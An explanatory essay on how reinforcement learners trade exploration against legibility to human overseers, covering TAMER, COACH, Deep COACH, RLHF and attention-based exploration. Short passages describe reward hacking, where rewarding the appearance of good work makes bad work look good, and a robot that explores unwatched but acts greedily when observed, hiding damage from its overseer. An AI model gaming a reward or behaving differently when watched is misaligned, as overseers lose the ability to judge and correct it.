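# Trading exploration for legibility so overseers can judge what a learner is doing

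## What do exploration and legibility mean, and why can they conflict?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by acting, getting a signal of how well that went, and adjusting to get more of the signal. Sometimes the signal comes from a person. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put a software agent in a square room in the video game Minecraft, with a gold block in the middle. The agent could move forward, turn left or turn right, and a person watching the screen answered with "good" or "bad" until it learned to walk to the block. If the agent had also picked an action at random once in a while, which it did not, it might have turned left when it was two steps from the block and heading straight for it.

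The person has to press a button, but it isn't obvious which one. The turn may be a random trial that doesn't reflect what the agent has learned, a mistake the agent will repeat whenever it stands in that spot, or a sign that it was never heading for the block.

Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best, in order to learn what they lead to. Behaviour is legible, roughly, when someone watching can correctly work out the reasons for it. A learner needs to explore, and its overseer, the person or system that watches and judges it, needs its behaviour to be legible.

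### Learning by trial and error

The *state* is the learner's situation at a given moment, here the picture of the room. An *action* is what the learner does next. A *reward* is a number returned after an action, and the *return* is the total reward over a run. Later rewards often count for less, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Arumugam and colleagues used a score like this to measure progress, but the agent never saw it. Reaching the block added 200 points and each step subtracted one, so an agent that needed 20 steps would have an undiscounted return of 180.

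The *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability and samples an action from that distribution. The learner tries to find a policy with a high expected return.

Many learners keep a running estimate of how good each action is. The action with the highest current estimate is the greedy action, and always taking it can keep a learner from finding a better one. Suppose a learner can pull one of two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 1, while the right gives 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. The learner pulls each lever once and happens to get 0 from the right one. Its estimates are now 1 for left and 0 for right, so it keeps pulling left forever. More experience doesn't help, because only pulling the right lever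 can correct the estimate for that lever.

The simplest remedy is to ignore the estimates a small fraction of the time. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes this ε-greedy rule, which takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε. With two levers and ε at 0.1, the learner pulls the neglected lever on about 5 pulls in 100. That is usually enough for its estimate to rise towards 2, and the greedy choice then switches to that lever. But the learner still pulls the worse lever about 5 times in 100, so designers often shrink ε towards zero as training goes on.

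The other simple method is to sample from a stochastic policy. In the common Boltzmann version, an action's probability is proportional to exp(estimate/τ), where τ, the temperature, sets how evenly the policy spreads its probability. *Entropy* is a measure of that evenness. In Murphy's worked example with τ at 1, two actions with estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 get probabilities of 45% and 55%, so the learner tries both about equally often. If the estimates are 1 and 9, it almost never tries the worse one. In both cases, the ε-greedy rule gives the worse action 5% and the better one 95%.

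When a learner using Boltzmann sampling departs from the greedy action, an overseer has some evidence that it rated the two actions about the same. A departure under ε-greedy gives no such evidence, because the random draw is as likely to pick a terrible action as a nearly good one.

### Feedback from people

The "good" and "bad" in the Minecraft room are *evaluative feedback*, a signal of approval or disapproval in response to observed behaviour. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) points out that the trainer needn't be able to perform the task, only to judge it accurately. Their later survey, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), compares the trainer to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete without being able to match the athlete's play.

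Designers have built learners that interpret a press of "good" in different ways. Some treat it as a label that the action was correct for that state. Others treat it as a reward, a number the learner tries to maximize. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) treats it as a judgment that the action was better than what the learner would usually do in that state. Under this last interpretation, the right button depends on the learner's current policy, which the trainer can't see and has to estimate from the actions on the screen.

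Language models mostly get less immediate human feedback, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes the basic steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect people's choices between answers to the same prompt and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Then they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

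Developers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Developers fit the reward model so that its scores make the observed choices likely. In the last stage they also subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want and hard optimisation tends to exploit its errors.

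RLHF changes what the basic terms refer to. The state is a prompt, and the action is normally a whole answer rather than a single step, with one reward for the entire answer. People judge the finished text and do not watch the model learn. The model still explores, because it samples its answers from a stochastic policy, and training can only reinforce answers that the model produced.

### What an overseer has to work out

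The word "legible" is used for several different things that overseers try to infer from behaviour. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) traces the meanings used in robotics to one source, the gap between what a person knows about a robot and the robot's own model or plan.

Someone sharing a table with a robot arm wants to know which cup it is reaching for, preferably before it gets there. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it early and correctly. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) credits the original formal version to Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in which the robot chooses the movement that makes the true goal most probable to the observer. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with an agent crossing a grid that contains three possible destinations. One path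 starts in a direction that makes sense for only one destination, while the early steps of another are consistent with all three, so an observer learns little until late.

Roboticists distinguish legible motion from *predictable motion*, which is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The two can call for different movements. When two cups stand side by side, the expected way to reach for one is more or less straight, but an observer couldn't tell from a straight reach which cup the robot is after. An exaggerated swing to one side would make the goal clear.

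The trainer in the Minecraft room chose the goal, so they already know what the agent should be doing. They need to know what the agent has learned so far, meaning what it would do if it stood in this spot again and whether it learned from the last correction. Here, behaviour is legible if the agent's actions reveal its current policy.

Legibility can apply to the correctness of a result rather than to the learner's policy. For example, a person reading a language model's mathematical proof may only care whether the proof is right. Output is checkable if it comes with reasoning that lets a weaker judge accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. An answer that persuades everybody regardless of its truth is therefore not checkable.

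Ordinary training does not automatically make a learner's reasoning legible. Murphy distinguishes outcome rewards, which score only the final answer, from process rewards, which also score the steps. An outcome reward does not directly value the quality of the steps, so muddled working that ends in the right number earns as much as a clean derivation.

There's no general reason why evidence about one of these properties should carry over to the others. An agent that always takes its greedy action has a policy that is fairly easy to read, but it can walk for a long time in a direction that fits several goals. A robot can make its goal unmistakable by sweeping its arm in a wide arc, while the observer has no idea whether the arc was a habit or a one-off trial. And when a proof passes line-by-line checking, an observer learns little about what the model would write next time. Observers also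 have different amounts of time. One glances at a moving arm for a second, another watches a learner for a quarter of an hour, and a third can reread a page as often as necessary. Even within robot planning, a plan can have one of these properties without another. Chakraborti and colleagues give cases in which an observer can tell exactly how a plan will finish but would not have expected the plan as a whole.

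### Where exploration gets in the way of legibility, and the reverse

Random actions make it harder for an overseer to tell what an agent has learned. In the example of the left turn in front of the gold block, suppose the agent follows an ε-greedy rule with ε at 0.1 and three possible actions. It turns left about 93% of the time if it rates turning left highest, but still does so about 3% of the time if it rates going forward highest. A left turn is therefore 28 times as likely if the agent has learned the wrong thing. That is strong evidence, but a trainer who was already 28-to-1 confident that the agent had learned the right thing would now be at even odds.

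If ε is raised to 0.5, the same turn is evidence of only 4 to 1. With a nearly uniform stochastic policy, the turn is hardly evidence at all, and the trainer would have to watch the agent in the same spot many times, which rarely happens in a live session. With no randomness, a single action shows which action the agent rates highest there.

Early in training, a learner's behavior may also show overseers very little about what it is being trained to do. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat that earns reward for keeping a room near 70°F and begins by switching the heater on and off at random. Someone who watched only that stage could not work out the target temperature, because the policy doesn't yet reflect it.

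How much it matters that a trainer can't easily tell exploratory actions from the ones the learner's policy prefers depends on what the feedback means. If "bad" only labels the action, a random left turn is fine to label, and arguably useful, because it shows the trainer an action that a greedy agent would not have taken. Exploration causes problems when the feedback judges the policy. A trainer who thinks a random action means the policy has gotten worse will punish the learner for a change that didn't happen, and one who dismisses a real mistake as exploration will leave it uncorrected.

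Legibility can also limit exploration, because a learner restricted to actions that its overseer can easily read will discover less. A trainer can press "bad" until an agent abandons its current choice, but can't reward an action the agent never tries. In the two-lever example, the most readable policy is to pull left every time, but a learner that follows it never finds out that the other lever is better. A robot that must reveal its goal early can't take a route that keeps the goal ambiguous, even if that route is faster. A language model confined to steps that a weaker judge can follow may never find a valid argument that looks strange.

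The conflict is worst when rewards are rare. A learner that gets no reward until it reaches some distant state may need a long run of apparently pointless actions to get there once, and an overseer would probably want to stop such a run.

Exploration and legibility conflict when the learner has to use the same actions to learn about the world and to inform the overseer about itself, which isn't always the case.

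### Building legibility in, and rewarding it

A designer who wants readable behaviour can build it into the system with a fixed rule. Arumugam and colleagues had their agent always take its highest-probability action, partly so that the trainer could make sense of what it did. Such a rule may reduce how much the agent learns, but the agent gains nothing by seeming readable, because its reward doesn't depend on readability.

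The alternative is to make the overseer's impression part of the reward. Graders might give higher marks for clear explanations, or a trainer might approve of behaviour that looks purposeful. *Legibility pressure* is any part of a training signal that rewards how behaviour or reasoning appears to an overseer. It is more flexible than a fixed rule because nobody has to define clarity in advance. But it reinforces whatever raises the overseer's opinion, which can include things that make bad work look good.

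This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. One class of bonuses provably cannot cause this problem. Each state is assigned a score Φ, and the bonus at each step is the change in score, γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). The intermediate scores cancel when the discounted bonuses are added up, so the policy that was best without the bonuses is still best with them.

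A bonus that leaves the best policies for the task unchanged might speed up learning, but if all of those policies are hard to read, they will stay hard to read. A bonus that makes the final behaviour legible must then move the learner to a policy that is somewhat worse at the task.

The distinction between design and reward isn't perfectly sharp. A robot that plans its movements to raise the probability an observer assigns to its true goal is also optimising how it appears. But its formula includes the true goal, so a movement that makes the observer confident of the wrong goal scores badly. A person grading a proof they cannot fully check has no such safeguard, because they can give a wrong proof that seems right the same mark as a correct one.

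## Why is a learner that acts at random hard for a person to train?

A random action can mislead a trainer about what a learner has learned. It can also receive praise or blame meant for a different action, because people press feedback buttons late. These problems affect TAMER and COACH, two methods of learning from live feedback, in different ways.

### TAMER predicts the trainer's feedback

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which treats feedback as a label on an action. The agent learns a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action a in state s. When the trainer gives feedback h, the agent adjusts the model to reduce the error h − Ĥ(s, a). It then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback in its new state. If the trainer gives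 no feedback, the agent leaves the model unchanged, since the trainer may have looked away or stopped training.

A TAMER agent doesn't add up future feedback the way an ordinary reinforcement learner adds up future reward. Knox and Stone argue that it doesn't need to, because an attentive trainer already considers where a move will lead and disapproves of a bad one soon after it happens. This makes learning fast. Agents that nine people trained to play Tetris cleared about 66 lines per game on average by the third game. One of the autonomous methods in their comparison needed 120 games to reach 50.

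None of these TAMER agents acted at random. The trainer's disapproval took the place of random exploration. Each "bad" lowers the predicted feedback for the current action until another action has a higher prediction, and the agent tries that one. Random actions wouldn't make the labels less reliable if TAMER's assumptions hold. But one of those assumptions is that trainers give the same feedback for the same action in the same state, whatever the learner usually does there.

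### COACH compares an action with the current policy

MacGlashan and colleagues tested that assumption with a virtual dog. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train the dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. In the first two rounds, some workers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw an alright dog that took a detour around them, and some saw a good dog that took the shortest path that avoided them. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

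People gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50. Those who had seen the bad dog gave the first step of the detour 9.8 on average, those who had seen the detour all along gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the good dog gave it −10.8. The feedback was *policy-dependent*, meaning that the same step in the same place earned praise or blame depending on what the dog had done before.

Their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as an estimate of the action's *advantage*:

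A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the expected return from following the current policy from s. Suppose one action leads to a return of 10 and the other to 4. If the agent takes the better action half the time, V is 7 and the better action has an advantage of +3. If it takes the better action 90% of the time, V is 9.4 and the advantage falls to +0.6. Once the agent always takes it, the advantage is zero. Trainers similarly taper off their praise as a learner improves.

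After each piece of feedback, COACH changes the policy as follows:

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

Here θ is the set of numbers that determine the policy, α is a step size, f is the feedback, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and ∇π(a|s) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. "Good" therefore makes the action more likely and "bad" makes it less likely. Dividing by π(a|s) corrects for how often the trainer judges each action. An action the agent takes 60% of the time receives three times as many judgements as one it takes 20% of the time, so each judgement counts for a third as much.

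The correction only works if the agent samples its actions from the policy. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) makes the same assumption when it proves that a modified COACH converges, whether the feedback consists of rewards, right-or-wrong labels or advantages. The paper also finds that the original version can settle on a worse policy because it ignores the discount factor.

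COACH also requires more of the trainer than TAMER does, because the trainer has to estimate the policy, and random actions make that estimate noisy. In the example above, an agent that takes the better action 90% of the time takes the worse one at least twice in about 8% of runs of five choices. A trainer who saw the worse action twice in five choices would estimate that the agent takes the better action 60% of the time and that the better action's advantage is +2.4, and would therefore give four times as much praise as the true advantage warrants.

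When feedback depends on the learner's current policy, TAMER can also treat a small reward as a reason to make an action less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid presses of the reward button. They then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it with a single press. The robot then drove forward, because one press was less than TAMER had predicted for staying still, and the prediction dropped below the one for driving. This can't happen under COACH, where any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

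Neither interpretation fits every trainer. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which some trainers mostly rewarded correct actions and others mostly punished wrong ones, and in which the instructions changed what a trainer's silence meant.

### One press covers several actions

People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. If the agent acts several times a second, it has done something else by then, and the designer has to decide which past actions the feedback applies to.

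TAMER spreads the credit according to a guess about reaction times. An action's share is the probability that the trainer was responding to it. This is the area, between the action's start and end, under a curve of likely response delays. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) proposes a curve based on a study of how long people take to respond in visual searches. Knox and Stone used a simpler rule for Mountain Car, a game in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely.

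The car took an action about every 0.15 seconds. If a press arrives just as one action ends, that action gets no credit, because nobody reacts that quickly. The three actions before it get 25%, 37.5% and 37.5% of the credit. If the agent had been ε-greedy, with ε at 0.1 and three possible actions, about 19% of presses would have credited at least one non-greedy action. *Deep TAMER* (2017), which describes a version for video games, tested a much wider window, from 0.28 to 4 seconds.

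COACH uses an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent actions:

e ← λe + ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

When feedback arrives, the learner changes θ by α · f · e, so the press affects every action in the record. Earlier actions get more weight when λ is closer to 1. The TurtleBot acted every 33 milliseconds. MacGlashan and colleagues started six steps back to allow for reaction time, and set λ to 0.95 for ordinary presses. The action six steps back gets a weight of 1, the one before it 0.95, and so on. These weights add up to 20, so the action the trainer most likely meant gets only 5% of the credit. For a stronger reward button, used to praise a long sequence of behaviour, they set λ to 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier still has about 70% of the full weight.

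Random actions inside the window therefore get credit and blame along with the other actions. If an agent walks up to the gold block but makes one random left turn on the way, praise for reaching the block also makes the left turn more likely. If the trainer presses "bad" because of the turn, the good steps before it become less likely.

In theory, much of this averages out. Shah and colleagues show that if the agent samples its actions and the trainer gives exact advantages, the feedback on later actions averages zero, so passing it back to earlier actions adds noise but doesn't push the policy in any consistent direction. But the noise may take a lot of feedback to average out, and a person training an agent for 15 minutes doesn't give very much.

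Knox and colleagues conjecture that people also reward what they expect an agent to do next, and cite an experiment with an agent in a virtual kitchen. When the agent faced an empty bowl or tray that it had never handled, 15 of 18 people rewarded it for that object. If an agent then acts at random instead of as expected, the trainer has praised an action that never happens, and the agent credits the praise to whatever it did before.

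### Deep COACH always takes its top action

Arumugam and colleagues adapted COACH to learn from raw images with a neural network, in the Minecraft room with the gold block. They dropped random sampling while a trainer was watching. Deep COACH, as they named the method, works like this:

1. The agent takes the action to which its policy gives the highest probability, and records that probability, p.
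2. It matches each press of "good" or "bad" to the action one step earlier, to allow for reaction time.
3. The press closes a window of up to ten steps, which the agent stores in memory.
4. At every step, the agent draws 16 stored windows and computes an eligibility trace for each, with λ at 0.35. Before any further adjustment, the last action in a full window gets about 65% of the weight, the one before it 23%, and the one before that 8%.
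5. The agent multiplies each action's contribution by an *importance ratio*, which is the action's probability under the present policy divided by p.
6. It adds an entropy bonus, with a coefficient of 1.5, which pushes the policy towards giving every action the same probability.

Before training began, when no trainer had to interpret the agent's behaviour, Arumugam and colleagues ran a random policy to collect 10,000 images of the room. They used these images to teach the first layers of the network to compress what the agent sees.

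The importance ratio is needed because the windows in memory come from older versions of the policy. If the old policy took an action 20% of the time and the new one would take it 40% of the time, each recorded instance should count double. This weighting gives the right average as long as the old policy took each action with the recorded probability.

A greedy agent always takes the action its policy makes most probable. Suppose the policy gives 0.36 to moving forward, 0.34 to turning left and 0.30 to turning right. The agent moves forward every time, but records the probability of doing so as 0.36. Its memory never includes a left or right turn from that spot, and no ratio can correct for this because there are no samples of those turns to multiply.

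Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that the theory requires sampling actions at random. They chose the greedy action anyway because they considered unreadable behaviour "a significant usability cost", and they say the update still captures the spirit of how the policy should change. That seems reasonable for a single action, since feedback of "bad" still makes that action less likely. But the convergence proofs for COACH don't cover Deep COACH, because it takes the greedy action instead of sampling.

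They also describe choosing actions greedily as consistent with the original COACH, but the algorithm MacGlashan and colleagues published samples its actions. Sampling may have mattered less on the TurtleBot because each action lasted a thirtieth of a second, so the trainer probably saw something closer to the average of many actions.

Greedy choice also fits poorly with the idea that feedback measures an action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than what the agent usually does in that state. If an agent always takes the same action in a state, that action's advantage is zero, so a trainer who judged the visible behaviour strictly by advantage would never give feedback. Real trainers presumably compare the agent with what it did earlier, or with what they want it to do.

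### A nearly even policy can look decisive

Suppose an agent moves forward with probability 0.36, moves left with probability 0.34, and takes a third action with probability 0.30. If it samples its actions, it will move forward five times in a row in about 0.6% of runs. Usually the trainer will see a mixture of all three actions and have no good way to tell which is most probable. The trainer would have to watch about 4,700 choices in the same spot for forward to have a 95% chance of being chosen more often than left, while the Minecraft agents learned their tasks in hundreds of steps. A greedy agent with the same policy would move forward all five times, so the trainer could see at once which action is most probable.

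The trainer can also easily change what the agent does. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score for each action, the probabilities depend on the scores through the Boltzmann formula with τ at 1, and the step size is 0.1. One press of "bad" after a forward step changes the probabilities to about 0.34, 0.35 and 0.31. Turning left is now the most probable action, so the agent turns left the next time it is in that spot.

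If the probabilities had started at 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the same press would have lowered the top one only to about 0.899. The trainer would need to press "bad" around 70 times before the agent did anything different, and would probably give up first.

Deep COACH has a large entropy bonus so that a little disapproval can change which action it takes. The bonus keeps the probabilities of the other actions close to the top action's. Entropy bonuses normally encourage exploration, because a learner that samples from a more even policy tries more actions, but Deep COACH always takes the top action instead of sampling.

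When a learner always takes the action it ranks highest, the trainer can't see how close the alternatives are unless the learner has some way to signal its uncertainty. For example, an agent that is close to indifferent throughout may go forward every time and then, after one press, turn left every time. To the trainer, it looks as if the agent had a firm habit and dropped it.

### What a greedy agent never tries

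Suppose turning right is the best action in that spot and moving forward is only acceptable. The trainer sees the agent move forward and presses "good", which changes the probabilities to about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29. The agent will keep moving forward as long as the trainer is content. The entropy bonus pulls all three probabilities back towards a third, but that alone doesn't make turning right the most probable action. Feedback in other places might do so by chance, because the network uses the same weights everywhere. An agent that sampled from the original policy would have had a 97% chance of turning right at least once in ten visits.

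Knox and Stone found that greedy choice explored enough for their tasks, but they say a learner needs another rule when the trainer doesn't know about some actions or can't judge their value. Both trainers in the Minecraft room knew what the three actions did, so greedy choice probably had very little downside there.

Greedy choice may be a bigger drawback in a game like Tetris. Most of the people who trained Knox and Stone's TAMER agents stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent any better, and the agents' policies didn't change after that. Methods that searched through many different strategies cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games. These methods differ from TAMER in too many ways to blame the gap on greedy choice, but the gap does show that the trainers stopped when their agents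 were still playing far below what was possible.

An agent can become better at a task than the person training it. In *Deep TAMER*, agents learning the video game Bowling outscored their trainers after seven minutes of training, and an expert player after 15. But a greedy agent may never try the better action, so the trainer may never get the chance to reward it.

### The Minecraft experiments

Arumugam and colleagues tested Deep COACH on walking to the gold block and on patrolling the edge of the room clockwise. They measured patrolling by tracking the agent's distance from the centre and its angle around it. They compared Deep COACH with Deep TAMER and with plain COACH, which had a simpler policy on top of the same image-compressing layers.

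In five trials of the first task, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach the block consistently after a few episodes, while plain COACH sometimes failed to reach it at all. In three runs of the patrol task, Deep COACH went around the room in a regular pattern. It sometimes cut through the middle late in training, but almost always recovered after a few more updates. Deep TAMER stopped often as it went around, and plain COACH moved with little regularity.

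Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes, with fewer than 100 feedback signals. On the first task, the early signals were mostly "bad", as one would expect if the trainer has to push a greedy agent from one action to the next. The two trainers had co-written the paper and knew how the algorithm worked, so the results show that the method can succeed with expert trainers. The paper leaves tests with ordinary users to future work.

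They also noticed that plain COACH sometimes became "locked" into a policy with such low entropy that no amount of feedback could stop it from repeating one action. This can happen because each press barely moves a policy that is already lopsided, as in the 0.90 example above. They suspect the cause was mapping a large number of image features directly onto a few actions.

Acting greedily doesn't solve the problem of delayed feedback. Deep TAMER sometimes got stuck turning left and right in a loop. The reported cause is that credit windows overlapped, so feedback on one turn was also credited to the opposite turn.

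The paper doesn't compare greedy actions with sampled ones. Deep COACH differs from plain COACH in its network, memory and entropy bonus, so its better results can't show that readable actions helped. The paper's claim that random actions would have confused the trainers is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure this effect.

### Do random actions make feedback less accurate?

No published experiment through 2026 appears to have varied how randomly a learner acts and measured how accurate people's feedback is.

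*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) comes fairly close. In the study, 20 university students with no machine learning experience helped an agent play Mountain Car. Ten judged the agent's last action, and the other ten told it which action to take next. The game has a known solution, accelerating in whatever direction the car is already moving, so the researchers could check every piece of advice against it.

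The students who recommended actions gave more accurate advice than those who judged them. One possible reason is that you don't have to interpret an agent's last action to tell it what to do next. But the groups also had different tasks, and the study can't separate these two explanations. Every agent followed an ε-greedy rule with ε at 0.05, so the results don't show what effect more or less randomness would have had. Repeating the judging half of the study with several values of ε would test that directly.

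In *How Humans Teach Agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) made an agent change its behaviour when the trainer gave feedback less often. They measured how often people gave feedback and how well the agent learned, but not whether the feedback was right. Other research tests whether people correct a robot better when its motion is legible, but it varies the motion and not the randomness of a learner.

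Feedback can be inconsistent for many other reasons. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined real-time feedback from 50 people on three games and found that they often gave very different scores to stretches of play that looked nearly identical. Some of the variation could be policy-dependent feedback of the kind MacGlashan and colleagues found with the dog, and some could come from slow reactions. An experiment on randomness would have to detect its effect despite this variation.

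If random actions do make trainers less accurate, learning is likely to suffer. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) used artificial trainers and varied how often they gave feedback and how consistently it was right. More frequent feedback didn't necessarily improve the learner's performance much, but more consistent feedback made a clear difference. When the feedback was inconsistent, learners collected more reward if they ignored some of it.

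## How can a learner explore while its overseer can still follow it?

A learner that always takes its greedy action is fairly easy to follow, but it may never discover a better one. Designers have looked for ways to keep some exploration without making the overseer guess what each action means. A learner can slow down when it is unsure, save its experiments for when someone is watching, or ask questions. Training can also let the learner try any action while reinforcing only the steps whose value an overseer could see beforehand.

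### Slowing down when unsure

Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal used gaze as a cue in a virtual kitchen where people taught an agent to bake a cake. Before acting, the agent looked at the objects it might use next, so it spent longer looking around when several actions seemed about equally good. Compared with people whose agent didn't look around, people who saw this cue gave more guidance when the agent was unsure and less when it wasn't.

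Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, used speed instead. A virtual dog in a small house learned commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room" from reward and punishment. It kept a probability for each task the trainer might have in mind, and used these to work out the probability p(a) that each action was the right next step. The entropy of those probabilities, H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a), is zero when the dog is certain. The time between steps, in seconds, was

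T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5)))

A dog that is certain which action to take steps about every half second. The time per step rises to 0.7 seconds when it gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and to 1.8 seconds when it is evenly split between them.

Sixty people on Mechanical Turk each trained two virtual dogs with different speed settings. The adaptive dog learned in significantly fewer steps than one that moved every half second, and didn't take significantly longer overall. It needed about as many steps as one that moved every two seconds, but much less time. Success rates didn't differ significantly. People were more likely to reward or punish the adaptive dog when it was moving slowly, which is when it most needed feedback.

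It isn't clear that trainers understood the slow steps as a sign of doubt. People often need more than half a second to react, so the trainers may have just had more time to press a button. Peng and colleagues told some trainers that the dog's behaviour depended on its confidence. Those trainers gave more feedback, but their dogs succeeded about as often and took about as much time and as many steps. Of the trainers with a preference, 73% chose the dog that moved at a constant speed because they found it easier to predict or control. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* also lists reliable responses among the main things that satisfy teachers, although it recommends a short delay before the agent responds.

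Strictly speaking, the dog never explored, because it always took the best action for the task it considered most likely. With an ε-greedy learner, the same speed rule would sometimes mislead the trainer. Such a learner acts at random just as often when it is confident, so the dog could make a random turn at full speed. The designer would need a separate cue for random actions, such as a light. The speed rule would also work poorly with Deep COACH, whose entropy bonus keeps the action probabilities nearly even. An agent with probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 would take almost exactly two seconds over every step, so the trainer would learn nothing from its speed.

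### Exploring while someone is watching

A robot that works in a home for months won't have a person supervising it all the time. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018), in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, make exploration depend on whether the person is paying attention. They build on policy shaping, a method from Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) that treats feedback as direct evidence about whether an action is right. If the trainer's feedback is correct with probability C, and an action has received Δ more "good" signals than "bad" ones, the probability that the action is right is

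C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8, one "good" makes the probability 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. The learner combines this probability with what it has learned from its own rewards.

*Information Transfer of Actions in Unexplored States using Policy Shaping* (Sarraf and Short, 2024) describes an attention rule under which an unsupervised robot can take only actions that a person has already approved. When a person is paying attention, the robot can try something new, and the person can correct or stop it.

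If the robot explores only while someone is watching, and someone watches for one hour of an eight-hour day, it gets an eighth of the exploration time that an unrestricted robot would have. An unsupervised robot can also end up in a situation where nobody has approved any action. Sarraf and Short propose that it should then choose actions similar to ones that people approved elsewhere. This will be safe only if the robot's measure of similarity captures the differences that matter, such as the difference between putting a plate down gently on a table and doing so on a hot stove.

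The robot could also ask for attention. In *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues let it request feedback from a busy teacher while avoiding frequent interruptions. This seems sensible when the robot is stuck, but each request takes some of the teacher's time.

The attention rule also skews the person's impression of the robot. They see it when it is experimenting the most, so they may think it is less reliable than it is on its own.

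### Exploring out of sight

A designer could instead have the robot explore overnight or in a simulator, then act greedily whenever someone is watching. This gives the overseer a clear display without limiting the robot's exploration. But the overseer is then judging a different policy from the one that explored.

This is a problem if the robot uses the feedback to update its exploring policy. In the COACH example, the returns were 10 and 4. If the exploring policy takes the better action 70% of the time, that action has an advantage of +1.8, and praise would still improve the policy. But the robot takes the better action every time in the display, so a trainer who judges by advantage would give no feedback.

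MacGlashan and colleagues found that real trainers also compare a learner with what they have seen it do before. An overseer who has seen only polished behaviour might therefore punish a step that someone who had watched the learner struggle would have praised.

The display also leaves out what happened during the trials, which hardly matters in a simulator but does when the robot is practicing in a kitchen. A robot that has learned to stack plates may have broken twenty of them along the way, and someone who approves of the final stacking hasn't approved of the breakage.

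*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a general trade-off in what an agent shows people. Filtering makes the agent's behaviour easier to understand but gives a less accurate account of it. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) recommends that explanations during training show both the current policy and how the person's guidance has affected it. A greedy replay shows only part of this. The designer could add a few exploratory runs, labelled as trials, but the overseer would then have more to watch.

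How much the mismatch matters depends on what the overseer is deciding. An overseer deciding whether to deploy the greedy policy should watch that policy. Someone training the robot, or responsible for what it does while it learns, also needs to know about the exploration.

### Asking questions that people can answer

A robot can also explore by showing a person two movements and asking which is better. It may not expect either movement to be the best, but the person knows they are options to compare and not a sign of what the robot will do next.

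In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) study how a robot should choose these questions. They represent what a person wants as a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the weights and updates it after each answer.

A popular method called *volume removal* favours questions whose answers the robot expects to be evenly split. Suppose the robot is learning how fast to move when it reaches for a plate, and every preferred speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. In Bıyık and colleagues' example, volume removal makes the robot ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. This question would be ideal if people always answered correctly, because either answer would rule out half the range. But hardly anyone could see the difference, so the answer would be nearly random.

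Bıyık and colleagues choose questions by *information gain* instead, which is how much the robot expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the person's preferences:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | preference)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew exactly what the person wanted, because people don't always choose the option they prefer. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

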